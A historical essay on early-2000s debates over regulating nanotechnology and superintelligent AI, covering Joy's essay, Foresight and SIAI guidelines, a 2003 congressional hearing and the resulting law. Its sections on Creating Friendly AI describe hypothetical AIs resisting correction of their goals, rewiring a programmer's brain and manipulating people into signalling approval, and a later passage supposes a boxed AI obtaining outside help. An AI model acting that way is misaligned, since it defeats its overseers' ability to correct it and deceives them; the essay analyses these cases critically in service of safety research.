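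Joy, who had his own doubts about software, could reply that poor software is also dangerous when people give it control of something important. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy collected common objections of this kind, including the claim that superintelligence is too far away to worry about. He answered that safety methods might take even longer to develop than superintelligence itself. This is a good reason to start safety research early, but it does not by itself show that researchers should stop building AI in the meantime.

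### Attention and agreement

Some readers sided with Joy. The Canadian science-fiction writer Robert J. Sawyer agreed about the dangers of AI in a response in the *Globe and Mail* on 16 March 2000. He referred to William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, in which a special police force restrains AIs. In a discussion under a reprint of his article, Sawyer still considered conscious AI a potential, though not certain, danger to humanity's existence (Sawyer 2015, *Bill Joy, 15 years on*).

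More people agreed with part of Joy's argument. Kurzweil accepted the dangers and a narrow form of relinquishment, Holland wanted regulation, and Brown and Duguid thought Joy was right to raise the alarm. Even Toth-Fejel once spent months depressed about grey goo, until he concluded that self-copying machines were much harder to design than he had feared. He expected humanity to "muddle through with only a few major catastrophes".

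The essay became famous regardless. The American Prospect called it the best known of several recent alarms about digital technology, and CreativePro's 2001 column *Notes from the Epicenter* called it "now infamous". In *One Half an Argument*, his reply to Lanier on Edge, Kurzweil wrote that it was not always clear whether Joy had another half to his manifesto, meaning some enthusiasm for what computers could do.

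A year after the essay appeared, Joy said that the technology industry had hardly responded. The longest replies to the essay had come from inventors, academics and writers speaking for themselves. They argued about whether he was right, but nothing in the debate required companies to change their research.

### Later judgements

*Wired* returned to the essay in its fifteenth-anniversary issue in 2008. Lucas Graves reported that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics had not advanced far enough for Joy's scenario to come true. His report was fair, but 2008 was too early to test the forecast well, since Joy had suggested 2030 for an intelligent robot and about twenty years for the breakthrough in molecular machines. The nanotechnology forecast did fail. Twenty-five years after the essay, *Quote of the Issue* noted that the kind of nanomachines Joy imagined still existed only in science fiction.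 This failure does not settle whether he was right about engineered disease or AI, which do not require such machines.

In *Accelerating AI* (2010), the American law professor John McGinnis made a legal and political case against banning AI. Unlike Lanier, he thought it quite plausible that machines would surpass human intelligence, and he expected computers to match the brain's processing capacity between 2025 and 2030. He opposed both relinquishment and heavy regulation because AI was becoming central to military power. He argued that countries that obeyed a ban would fall behind those that did not, and he feared that the worst governments would gain the most. He also thought it would be very difficult to stop individuals from doing the research, even within a single country.

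McGinnis wanted the US government to support *friendly AI* instead, which he defined as AI that does not harm people or limit their freedom "through either malevolence or stupidity". If friendly AI came first, it might help prevent more dangerous kinds. It could also help governments judge the risks of other technologies, such as nanotechnology and biotechnology, which were changing too fast for ordinary policymaking.

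His argument is strong against a ban that only some countries observe, but it assumes that advanced AI would give its owner an advantage. If nobody could control it, the country that built it would be in as much danger as its rivals. A government that believed this would have a reason to stop even if others continued, much as the United States had given up biological weapons.

McGinnis thought fear of uncontrollable AI came from the mistaken idea that machines would share human malevolence. Bostrom's park bench example had already shown in 1998 that a superintelligence could destroy people without malice. McGinnis's definition of friendly AI allowed for such harm, but his policy depended on researchers learning to prevent it before someone built dangerous AI.

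## Voluntary guidelines in place of law, 2000 to 2001

Many people who rejected Joy's proposal still wanted some control over the technologies he feared. Two organisations that favoured those technologies drew up rules for developers to adopt voluntarily. The Foresight Institute put guidelines for molecular nanotechnology online in 2000, and SIAI published guidelines for AI in 2001. Foresight expected governments to enforce some version of its rules eventually, whereas SIAI thought legislation would make a safe superintelligence less likely.

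### The Foresight rules for self-copying machines

The Foresight Institute had started work on guidelines before Joy published his essay. In February 1999 it held a three-day workshop in Monterey, California, with a partner organisation, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing. The twelve participants, who included Drexler, Merkle and the law professor Glenn Reynolds, agreed on a draft. According to *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006), they were still debating whether the draft was ready for wide publication when Joy's essay came out. They invited Joy to discuss it in May 2000, and then put a revised version online for public comment.

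Foresight modeled its guidelines on the American gene-splicing guidelines that followed the Asilomar conference. It pointed out that privately funded laboratories had submitted their research plans for review even though they did not have to follow those guidelines. But those laboratories were joining an existing government system that bound every researcher the government funded, whereas Foresight had no grants to withhold.

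The central rule, which Kurzweil had cited against Joy, was that nobody should build a machine able to copy itself in the natural environment. Besides broadcast instructions and dependence on an artificial ingredient, Foresight suggested routing the control signals through the whole device, so that a broken-off part would not work alone, and programming the machine to stop after a set date.

Other rules were meant to keep self-copying machines from evolving. Living things evolve because some copying errors produce offspring that still work, and a few of these work better than their parents. Foresight wanted any machine that carried its own building instructions to encrypt them so that a single copying error would scramble the whole blueprint. A faulty copy would then be useless instead of slightly different, leaving no working variants for natural selection to favor. The guidelines also discouraged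 mutation outside sealed laboratories and called for self-copying systems to keep records that investigators could trace.

An engineer could check most of these rules by examining a design. But a less benevolent developer could leave them out, as More had admitted of such safeguards. Neil Jacobstein, who led the later revisions, conceded in 2006 that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls. He thought defence against such people might require the kind of "immune system" that Joy had feared would attack the living world.

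### How developers would be made to comply

Foresight relied mainly on financial incentives and control over access to the technology to encourage compliance. Insurers could offer discounts to organisations that certified their compliance. Companies with the means of molecular manufacturing would share them only with responsible developers who had agreed to the guidelines, but anyone could buy the finished products unless these threatened global security. Governments, companies and individuals who refused to follow the guidelines would, if possible, find it harder to obtain technology, intellectual property and customers. Anyone who misused the technology would face legal liability and, where appropriate, prosecution.

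A discount influences only developers who buy insurance. Joy suggested at the May meeting that the guidelines should require developers to buy it. The discount would then influence all of them, but somebody would have to impose the requirement. Restricting access has a similar weakness, because it fails once one owner breaks the rules by selling the technology to an outsider or a group develops it independently.

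Foresight wanted the guidelines to become specific enough for a legally enforceable framework, perhaps with laboratory certification, surprise inspections and stiff penalties. Whether developers would need more controls depended partly on how well the voluntary ones worked. For the time being, the participants did not endorse any treaty. They argued that a completely effective ban might avoid the risks, but that one that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave development to the 0.01 per cent who evaded it.

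The same 0.01 per cent could also ignore voluntary rules. Foresight would answer that, under such rules, responsible developers also have the technology and can use it for defence. Like Merkle's answer at Stanford, this depends on whether nanotechnology favours defenders or attackers.

### The Singularity Institute's first mission

Yudkowsky and two others founded SIAI in 2000 to write a seed AI themselves and guide it to superintelligence, a mission SIAI later changed. In an April 2001 email to a journalist, *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*, Yudkowsky complained that people were angry with SIAI for having no code when it was begging for money to start writing some.

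SIAI, however, had a theory behind its recommendations for developers. It set out the recommendations in "Guidelines on Friendly AI" and explained the reasoning in *Creating Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length document. SIAI circulated drafts of the document for comment and launched version 1.0 on 15 June 2001. *Creating Friendly AI* applied the term *Friendly AI* to systems that can make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit people without harming them.

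In 1998 he had wanted programmers to leave morality to the machine, but he now thought they had to design it to be friendly. He ruled out any safeguard that depended on keeping the AI stupid or giving it false beliefs, since neither would last once it began to improve itself, and he assumed that people could not restrain it by force. He summarised his alternative in the April email: "Friendliness is not imposed, it's what the AI *wants* to do". Bostrom had asked for much the same thing in 1998.

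### Goals that the AI can correct

Yudkowsky started from the problem of an AI that is certain its goals are right. Suppose it has three goals and its programmers decide to remove one. The AI predicts that it will pursue all three if it stops the programmers and only two if it lets them proceed. It judges both futures by its current goals, so it stops them, even if it has no wish for power or survival. A mistake in the original goals would therefore be permanent.

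His remedy was to have the AI treat its stated goal as a description of something outside itself, much as a map describes a piece of land. The description could be wrong or incomplete. He called this *external reference semantics*. If a plan has a 90 per cent chance of meeting the current description, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being correct, then the plan has a

0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81,

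or 81 per cent, chance of achieving what the AI is really supposed to achieve. The AI does not know what is missing from its description, but it is more likely to find out if the programmers can still talk to it. It therefore has a reason of its own to let them correct it.

The programmers' statements then become evidence about the right goal. Yudkowsky illustrated this with an AI that is 90 per cent sure a plan is friendly. It expects its programmers to object to most unfriendly plans and almost never to object to friendly ones. Out of 100,000 imagined cases, its expectations are:

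| | Programmer approves | Programmer objects | Programmer is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan is friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| Plan is unfriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |

If the programmer objects, even in one sentence, the AI's estimate of the chance that the plan is unfriendly rises from 10 per cent to 9,000 ÷ 9,009, or 99.9 per cent. If the programmer says nothing, the AI's confidence in the plan rises slightly, from 90 to about 95 per cent, because programmers are more likely to comment on bad plans than good ones.

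Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to consider how it came to have its goals. Its programmers could have made a mistake in deciding what they wanted, putting it into words or writing the code. An AI with what he called *causal validity semantics* would give no authority to a goal that resulted from such a mistake. It would try to work out what its programmers had been trying to do and repair the goal accordingly. Bostrom had suggested something similar in February 1999, in much less detail.

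Yudkowsky added further protections against mistakes that the AI might not notice in time. It would have rules of caution that it understood and agreed with, such as checking before it did anything drastic. It would also work through imagined cases in which its own design was faulty, to see whether it would have recovered. *Creating Friendly AI* also describes a "controlled ascent", in which programmers ask an AI capable of a hard takeoff to wait while they catch up. This was the nearest thing to a moratorium in SIAI's plans, and it applied only to SIAI's own AI. Yudkowsky wanted any such delay to be short, so that a less careful project could not overtake SIAI.

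### An AI revises a badly stated goal

In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a programmer tells an AI to love its mother and father, meaning its programmers. The AI concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of her. She protests, and what the AI does next depends on its design.

If the AI treats the goal as correct by definition, her protest makes no difference. Revising the goal would lead to fewer copies of her, so the AI keeps making them.

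The programmers might try to fix this by giving the AI a higher goal of making her satisfied with its goals. The AI then drops the plan to copy her, but realises that it could satisfy her far more by rewiring her brain. When she objects to that too, it replies that she will soon be completely happy with the idea.

An AI that tries to work out what she meant accepts her correction at once, but it transformed the American Midwest while they were talking.

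In the last version, the AI thinks before it acts. It still believes that she probably wants copies of herself, but it remembers having misunderstood goals before. Stopping to ask would take only ten seconds, while acting without asking would destroy the Midwest if it is wrong. It asks, she says no, and it becomes more inclined to ask next time. Using the numbers in the table, an AI that had been 90 per cent sure of its plan would now give that plan a 0.1 per cent chance of being friendly.

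The example is a good argument that accepting correction is not enough, because an AI also has to doubt itself before doing something irreversible. But the last AI succeeds partly because it already knows that its programmer would mind losing the Midwest. Yudkowsky assumed that programmers could teach an AI this kind of knowledge, and he had no code to test that assumption.

He identified some ways the design might fail. Unless programmers defined the AI's goal very carefully, its real goal might become whatever signal changed its stated goal. It would then try to get people to type "you have been friendly", whether or not it had been. Its trust in the programmers was also circular, since the programmers themselves had told it that they were trustworthy. If it found that they had lied about something basic, it might have to discard nearly everything they had taught it. He therefore told programmers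 never to lie to it or exaggerate how sure they were.

### The case against rules from Congress

The policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI* marks regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and "selective support", which means speeding up the technology one prefers, with a plus sign. In the section against regulation, originally numbered 4.2.1, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not want Congress to enact even his own recommendations, and that he expected any rules it did adopt to be "completely unworkable".

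One reason was that he expected lawmakers to choose whatever sounded safest. Every compulsory design feature he had heard proposed was meant to be unbreakable or impossible to remove, like Asimov's laws of robotics. On his theory, an unbreakable goal made an AI dangerous because nobody could correct it. He feared that regulators would see an AI's ability to revise its goals as a loophole and make developers remove it. This is a reasonable worry for someone who accepts his design, but it is an argument only against bad rules, and he had little evidence about what Congress would do with expert advice.

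Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could enforce good rules. Comparing his own guidelines with Foresight's, he argued that an inspector could check fairly easily whether a molecular machine encrypted its blueprint and, with more difficulty, might check whether an AI treated its goals as uncertain. But nobody could check whether the AI's programmers had fooled themselves about what they were teaching it. He likened such rules to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, which is divided into parts that people can understand and change separately. Good programmers would do this anyway, while bad ones would write code that only looked modular. He did not believe that any law could guarantee a Friendly AI and also be verifiable in court.

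This is a very high standard. A building code can prevent some collapses without guaranteeing that every building will stand. A law that forbade a few obviously reckless practices, or made developers report what they were building, could likewise reduce the danger. Yudkowsky came closest to considering this when he discussed a review board of distinguished scientists. He accepted that such a board would help if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, but he thought the damage to the better projects would likely outweigh that benefit.

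Instead he favoured informal pressure from people who understood the theory and could judge each project freely. Lists of design features and test problems might help them, but he did not want anyone to rely on the lists alone. He also expected to improve the theory, and thought politics would slow that down.

He replied briefly to Joy that "we" could not relinquish AI because humanity was not united enough to decide this. Even if most countries banned it, he wrote, growing computer power would eventually put it within one person's reach, much as he had argued in 1998. He suggested that anyone who thought they could halt the progress of computers should first try abolishing nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

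He also thought fear led people to compare risks badly. Suppose a policy has a 5 per cent chance of avoiding all danger to humanity's survival and a 95 per cent chance of leading to a 90 per cent risk of disaster. The total risk is

0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855,

or 85.5 per cent, which is far worse than accepting a 20 per cent risk from the start. The arithmetic is right, but Yudkowsky chose the figures as an illustration. They settle the question only for someone who already agrees that a failed attempt to stop AI would be so much more dangerous than building it.

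### Whether the ablest researchers would be the most careful

In place of law, Yudkowsky relied on the talent of AI developers to make their work safe. He argued that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be best able to make AI friendly. He thought safety would not slow them down much, because he expected even a project in a great hurry to spend less than a tenth as much programming time on friendliness as on the rest of the AI.

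The argument assumes that competence and caution go together. A researcher may be able to make an AI safe and still not try, because of commercial pressure or because he thinks it unnecessary, as Yudkowsky himself did in 1998. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, objected that the companies and governments that owned the most powerful AIs would choose the AIs' goals, whatever the researchers wanted.

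In 2001 Yudkowsky thought that creating any AI took more genius than making one friendly, so a team that could create an AI could probably make it friendly. He recognised that this assumption would weaken with time, because faster computers would make AI easier to create without making friendliness any easier. Eventually a team could be able to create an AI but not to make it friendly. He thought that if there were far more computing power than needed, a project that ignored safety would finish ahead of the others, and that humanity might survive ten leading projects but not a hundred.

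Yudkowsky concluded that SIAI should build a Friendly AI early, while the work still required exceptional people. That follows if SIAI was able to build one, but if it was not, then by the same reasoning there would be a period when less able teams built AI and only persuasion restrained them. He would have said that law could not restrain them either, because inspectors would still be unable to verify that an AI was friendly.

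### Who adopted the guidelines

No company or laboratory is known to have adopted Foresight's guidelines. In April 2003, Christine Peterson of Foresight still described them to a committee of the House of Representatives as drafted for review and in need of cooperation from the private sector (*Molecular Manufacturing*, 2003). According to Jacobstein, the aim had been for organisations that sponsored research to endorse and adopt the guidelines, but open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation "made acceptance difficult". In 2004 he rewrote them as scorecards on which developers, companies and governments would rate their own compliance from zero to five. His 2006 history of the guidelines names many reviewers and conferences but no adopters.

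The guidelines applied to little that existed at the time. Nanotechnology companies sold products such as carbon nanotubes and other tiny particles, which might be harmful to inhale but could not copy themselves. In 2004, Drexler and a colleague, Chris Phoenix, argued that molecular manufacturing did not need general-purpose self-copying machines and could instead use specialised tools fixed in place, like the robots on an assembly line. This made Foresight's central rule easier to follow, so obeying it would be little evidence of how a developer would behave when safety was expensive.

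SIAI's guidelines drew praise, but no one outside SIAI is known to have adopted them. Ben Goertzel, then chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, called *Creating Friendly AI* the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years, and Drexler also endorsed it. But Goertzel did not come to share its confidence in design. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee a friendly AI and proposed ways to improve the odds. SIAI itself had no AI in 2001 to apply the guidelines to. In May 2004, SIAI's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) revised the part of the underlying theory that defined what a Friendly AI should try to do.

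## The United States Congress in 2003

Foresight wanted developers to follow its rules voluntarily at first, and Yudkowsky wanted Congress to stay out of AI altogether. By early 2003, however, Congress was preparing a law on nanotechnology, mainly to fund research. The bill, H.R. 766, would give a basis in law to the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a programme through which several federal agencies already coordinated their work. It also provided for research on social and ethical concerns. Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, used the occasion to ask about machines more intelligent than people.

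### The hearing of 9 April 2003

The House Science Committee held a hearing on how nanotechnology might affect society. In the hearing's charter, printed in *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), the committee credited Joy's *Wired* essay with energising the debate about rapid technological change, and added that many experts had dismissed his predictions as better suited to science fiction. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, published in November 2002, had since given a wider public a story about intelligent, self-copying nanorobots that attack people. The committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, said he did not fear grey goo, but worried that the debate itself might turn into grey goo.

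Kurzweil, the first of four witnesses, repeated the case against broad relinquishment that he had made in 2000. He also explained why anyone would want a self-copying machine. A single device the size of a few molecules is useless, so a manufacturer needs billions or trillions of them, and the cheapest way to make that many is to have the devices copy themselves.

Kurzweil was also more candid than before about the limits of safeguards. Under Merkle's broadcast architecture, for example, an attacker could alter a machine so that it kept the copying instructions it received and passed them on to its copies. Designers could give the machine too little memory to hold all the instructions, but the attacker could add memory. Designers could also encrypt the instructions, but people had easily defeated the protection on music files. Kurzweil concluded that all safeguards work only against attackers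 below a certain level of skill, so defenders have to keep improving them.

Langdon Winner, a political theorist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, objected to Kurzweil's comparison with computer viruses. He argued that viruses stay inside computer systems, while the products of nanotechnology would enter people's bodies and the environment. He wanted small, contained trials first, so that nobody released something that could not be recalled. Kurzweil answered that nobody proposed to release self-copying machines into nature. This answer did not address accidents or ordinary nanomaterials, which cannot copy themselves but are very hard to collect once they have spread.

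Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, distinguished the tiny particles that companies were already selling as nanotechnology from molecular manufacturing, which was also called nanotechnology. She thought molecular manufacturing would matter far more and might be a couple of decades away. She considered deliberate abuse its most serious danger, ahead of accidents.

Peterson rejected a moratorium on molecular manufacturing, partly because she expected other countries to carry on. She also argued that delay could make the technology more dangerous. In 2003 a development project would have to be large, so outsiders could monitor it fairly easily. As laboratories everywhere acquired better tools, smaller groups could do the same work in places that were hard to watch. She therefore thought the safest course might be a fast, well-funded project that all interested parties could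 observe, and estimated that it would take 10 to 15 years. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument about AI and cheaper computers.

Her plan conflicted with her own warning to the committee that it would be "militarily disastrous" if neither the United States nor another democracy got there first. A government that believed this would have a strong reason to hide its best work from the observers her plan relied on.

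All of this assumed that somebody could build the machines. David Wu, a Democrat from Oregon, asked why a small self-copying machine should be possible when nobody had built a large one. Peterson replied that some things are easier at the molecular scale, because an atom is either in the right place or the wrong one, while the parts of a large machine are never perfect. Kurzweil said living cells proved that such systems can exist, but accepted that building one was several generations of technology away. Peterson asked Congress to have a group of unbiased physicists hear both sides and judge whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. She said people were transferring their hopes and fears about it to the particles already in use.

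### Who should judge the research

Vicki Colvin, a chemist who directed a nanotechnology centre at Rice University in Texas, thought the fear of nanorobots distracted people from the more ordinary risks of very small particles, which can reach parts of the body that larger ones cannot and may behave differently there. A silver bracelet is harmless, but people who swallow enough nanoscale silver turn blue. Some sunscreens already contained nanoscale ceramics, and she said no one knew whether this was a cause for concern.

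Colvin also explained why so few people were studying the risks of nanotechnology. She said that scientists would rather discover a cure for cancer than discover that a new material causes it, and that agencies do not win funding by publicizing the drawbacks of the work they support. The Environmental Protection Agency had recently received more than a hundred proposals for using nanotechnology and only a handful for studying its effects on the environment. She guessed that less than one per cent of the nearly $1 billion to be spent on nanotechnology that year would pay for work on its social, ethical and environmental effects, and she asked Congress to reserve five per cent for that work.

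Winner agreed that somebody should do this research but did not want to leave it to professionals. He advised against a "Nanoethicist Full Employment Act", because people who study the ethics of a technology tend to grow comfortable with its developers and, in his view, rarely say no. He proposed panels of ordinary citizens, chosen much like juries, who would hear experts from different sides and write reports with policy advice. His main example was nuclear power, where a small circle of planners had avoided public discussion of cost, safety and waste. Public support collapsed when those problems came out in the 1970s and 1980s.

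Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, objected. He did not want sociology and literature majors setting goals for engineers, and he thought panels would give a platform to "the very nuts" who had stirred up opposition to genetically modified food in Europe. He also feared that scientists would have to pass their inventions through a bureaucratic filter before the public could use them.

Kurzweil shared the dislike of bureaucracy but distinguished debate from regulation. He thought an open discussion, even a partly ill-informed one, was better than the breakdown of trust over modified crops. Winner replied that engineers can explain how a machine works but have no special knowledge of what it will mean in other people's lives. Rohrabacher's fear of a filter would be a good objection to panels that could block research, but Winner's panels could only advise. The weakness of his idea was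 that neither Congress nor the agencies would have to follow the advice.

### Sherman's question

Sherman told the witnesses that intelligence was "the most explosive thing in the universe", because it had produced nuclear weapons. Less than a decade after Albert Einstein's 1939 letter warned President Roosevelt that such weapons were possible, it was necessary to stop them from spreading. Sherman wondered whether the next intelligence would be humanity's offspring or its competitor. Then he asked each witness how many years it would take for any branch of nanotechnology to produce an intelligence greater than that of any known human.

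| Witness | Answer | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 26 years | 2029 |
| Colvin | 45 years | 2048 |
| Winner | "I hope never" | None |
| Peterson | 25 to 30 years | 2028 to 2033 |

These forecasts were mostly offhand. Sherman had run out of time and told the witnesses to shout out a number, preferably one so distant that nobody would hold them to it. Kurzweil's figure came from years of published projections, but Colvin's research was on materials. A few minutes later she called technology forecasting "a dangerous game" and said such possibilities were too far off to study accurately. Peterson was surprised that the question had come up.

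Sherman later described the answers as more uniform than they were. In *Engineered Intelligence*, a speech he first gave in 2007 and updated in 2013, he said the experts at the hearing had agreed that a computer would exceed human intelligence in roughly 25 years and pass the Turing test, in which a machine must be indistinguishable from a person in written conversation (Sherman, 2007). Only two of the four witnesses had given a figure near 25 years, and his question had not mentioned the test.

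Only Winner's answer questioned whether anyone should build such a mind. He thought most people would be distressed to learn that researchers were working towards a successor to the human species, and asked why taxpayers should fund it. Kurzweil said the result would be an improved human species, not a successor. Some people with Parkinson's disease already had electronic implants in their brains, and he expected such additions to continue gradually. Winner pointed out that most of the world's six billion people had no part in these projects and might want a say. He did not propose a ban, but he had identified a problem that Kurzweil's reply did not address. Although patients choose their own implants, other people have no say in whether they will share the world with superintelligent beings.

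### The rejected set-aside

The committee amended and approved the bill in early May. According to The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003), Sherman and Chris Bell, a Texas Democrat whose district included Rice University, asked their colleagues to reserve five per cent of the research money for social and ethical questions. The committee voted this down.

The proposal had a precedent in the Human Genome Project, which had spent three to five per cent of its budget on the ethical, legal and social effects of its work. Colvin and Kurzweil both recommended the same for nanotechnology. There was also evidence that encouraging such research without reserving money for it did not work. In 2001 the National Science Foundation, a large funder of American research, had invited proposals on the social effects of nanotechnology. Few people applied, and it funded none of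 them. The National Academy of Sciences reviewed the programme in 2002 and found that social scientists had been competing with engineers for the same grants, and that the review committees included no social scientists.

The sum at stake was large for this kind of research. The final law authorised about $3.68 billion over four years, so a five per cent share would have been

0.05 × $3.68 billion = $184 million,

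or $46 million a year. By comparison, Colvin testified that the Environmental Protection Agency had set aside $500,000 the year before for work on environmental effects. An authorisation is only permission to spend, and Congress decides the actual amounts each year, but a fixed percentage would have applied to whatever it provided.

Sherman called the vote shortsighted and compared the technology to nuclear weapons. He told *The Hill* that Einstein had given Roosevelt about six years' notice and that "the Einsteins out there" owed the public more this time. He was thinking of biology at least as much as computers. He doubted engineers could make a computer self-aware and ambitious, but genetic engineers started with living material that already had both traits. He asked whether people would recognise a 900-pound creature with two 50-pound brains as one of themselves.

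### The clause on artificial intelligence

The House passed its nanotechnology bill on 7 May by 405 votes to 19, according to the NIH's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*. The Senate had its own bill, and the two chambers negotiated a common text over two months in the autumn, as Semiconductor Digest's *U.S. House sends nanotechnology bill to Bush for expected signature* (2003) reported. President George W. Bush signed it on 3 December as Public Law 108-153.

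In Section 2 of the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), Congress listed what the federal nanotechnology programme must do. The tenth item is to ensure that people consider ethical, legal, environmental and other social concerns while they develop the technology. These concerns include the possible use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and to develop artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity".

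The programme has to meet this duty in four ways:

- It must set up research to identify such concerns and publish the results widely.
- The nanotechnology research centres that it funds must include work on social, ethical and environmental questions.
- It must combine this work with the technical research as far as possible.
- It must hold regular public discussions, for example through citizens' panels, which Winner had asked for.

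A second provision ordered the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study whether nanotechnology needed standards, guidelines or other strategies for responsible development. The study's subjects included self-copying machines, their release into nature, defensive technologies and the use of nanotechnology to develop AI. The results were due by 10 June 2005.

The law required officials to consider a concern about AI, but it did not restrict AI or specify what to do if the concern proved serious. It set no minimum funding for the work and did not define "human capacity". The clause covered AI only where nanotechnology helped to create it, which excluded a dangerous program running on ordinary computer chips. It applied to a government research programme, so private companies that took no federal money had no duties under it. Congress made the concern a research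 topic and did not provide for the inspectors Joy had wanted, who would have had access to company networks.

The clause probably originated with Sherman. H.R. 766 did not mention AI when it was introduced in February. Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* reported that in May the committee added a clarification, sponsored by Sherman, that research on social and ethical concerns would include the possible development of "nonhuman intelligence". The final law covers the same subject in different words and adds the enhancement of human intelligence. It is not clear whether Sherman, another member or the staff who negotiated the compromise rewrote the passage between May and November.

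### From self-copying machines to toxic particles

While Congress worked on its bill, a call for governments to halt the commercial production of new nanomaterials until they had assessed the risks was attracting attention. The ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation that had fought genetically modified crops, made the call in 2002 and repeated it in a long report in January 2003. Its main argument was that companies were putting manufactured particles into products when almost nobody had studied their effects on people or the environment.

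This was a true moratorium, and it was much easier to define than Joy's relinquishment because it covered existing materials made by companies that regulators could find.

Some members of Congress were hostile to the idea. Nick Smith, a Michigan Republican, complained in a written statement for the April hearing that some groups wanted a complete moratorium on nanotechnology research and sales. He accused them of scaremongering and of unfairly presenting nanotechnology as "the next asbestos". He did not name the groups, and ETC had called in 2002 for a narrower moratorium, on commercial production. Kurzweil also associated critics of nanotechnology with the campaign against genetically modified crops, and thought existing safety rules were sufficient for nanoparticles.

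Colvin, who wanted the industry to succeed, used the asbestos comparison herself that morning. She said that failing to test asbestos and the pesticide DDT before industries grew up around them had badly harmed society and the companies involved. She proposed studying the materials first and regulating them afterwards. She and ETC therefore agreed that evidence was missing, but disagreed about whether companies could go on selling the particles in the meantime. Colvin's order is reasonable if the harm is mild or appears quickly. It is riskier for something like asbestos, which causes disease decades after people inhale it, by which time many people have been exposed.

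She also told the committee that campaign groups had brought the issue to the highest levels of government in England. In June 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society, the country's national academy of science, and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. Their report, published in July 2004, recommended only a partial moratorium. It called for Britain to prohibit the deliberate release of free nanoparticles into the environment, for instance to clean up polluted soil, until research showed that the benefits outweighed the risks. It also recommended that factories and laboratories treat manufactured nanoparticles as hazardous, and that independent experts assess their safety before companies put them in consumer products.

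The academies gave grey goo little weight because they had found no evidence in the scientific literature that such self-copying machines could be built. Colvin had taken a similar position in Washington. When Boehlert asked the witnesses for the most serious legitimate concern about nanotechnology, Kurzweil named self-copying, while Colvin named risks to health and the environment. She noted that the official goals of the National Nanotechnology Initiative did not include self-copying machines. Even Peterson, whose organisation existed because of molecular manufacturing, agreed that studies of existing particles needed more money.

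The shift in concern to small particles had good practical reasons. A toxicologist can give particles to an animal and measure the damage, but nobody could run an experiment on a superintelligent machine, because none existed. Regulators could extend existing laws on chemicals, workplaces and cosmetics to cover smaller particles. People were also already rubbing the particles on their skin. But the evidence about particles had no bearing on superintelligence. Congress had made superintelligence a concern of the nanotechnology programme because people expected molecular parts to supply the computing power for it. Once nanotechnology came to mean sunscreen and carbon nanotubes, its critics and regulators had little reason to think about AI.

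### After the law

The National Research Council published its review in 2006, after the deadline. On the question Peterson had raised, it concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how well molecular manufacturing systems would eventually perform. In 2008 an NSF-funded centre at Arizona State University convened citizen panels in six parts of the country to discuss the use of nanotechnology and related fields to enhance human abilities. This was close to what Winner had proposed, and it addressed the half of the clause about people. No rule or safety programme for AI is known to have come from the other half.

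Sherman continued to raise the subject in *Engineered Intelligence*, where he argued that computers would help design more intelligent computers, in what he called a positive feedback loop. He doubted that keeping a malevolent machine in a box would be safe, because some people would give it hands in return for a good stock tip. But he took comfort in the distinction between intelligence and ambition, which he defined as an instinct to survive combined with a desire to change the world to do so. He observed that his washing machine, unlike his pet mouse, did not mind being turned off. He had urged DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to develop useful computers that lacked self-awareness, or at least ambition. He thought that if people planned ahead, they could benefit from powerful computers and then pause to decide whether to create a new intelligent species.

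The distinction is useful, but it offers less safety than Sherman hoped. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that an AI certain of its goals may resist correction even if it has no survival instinct. A washing machine is safe mainly because it cannot plan, and a machine that can plan might still behave more like the mouse, even without that instinct.

Sherman later tried to address the issue through AI directly instead of through nanotechnology. In *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (Sherman, 2021), he proposed inserting "including AI safety and control" into a bill before the Science Committee. In *Issues of the Day* (Sherman, 2023), he told the House that engineered intelligence would not affect people until the second half of the century, later than any date the witnesses had given him twenty years before.

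By 2026 his proposals dealt with existing companies. In *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, Sherman (2026) asked Congress to declare, in a nonbinding "sense of Congress", that the government should work with leading AI companies on research to control AI systems' ability to develop self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation and self-replication. In a companion amendment, he sought to widen a definition in the same bill to cover AI that could cause a widespread loss of human control.

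## Bill Hibbard's proposed AI law and Eliezer Yudkowsky's objections

A month after Sherman questioned the witnesses in Washington, Bill Hibbard, an American scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, began pressing for a law that would regulate AI directly. He shared Joy's fear of intelligent machines but thought a ban was impossible. He instead wanted the government to control what the machines valued. On 29 May 2003 he posted a draft law to the SL4 mailing list, with a numerical threshold and an enforcement plan. Yudkowsky, who opposed regulation at the time but would support a ban two decades later, told him that the design the law required was fatal.

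### The 2001 proposal

Hibbard first published his basic position in a column for computer graphics specialists, prompted by Kurzweil's popular talk at their annual conference. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, thought Kurzweil's forecast of intelligent machines in about 30 years was too optimistic, and expected them within about 100. He imagined them running on the servers behind everyday objects and talking with billions of people at once. Because a network becomes more valuable as more people join it, he thought one or a few such minds would end up in close contact with everybody.

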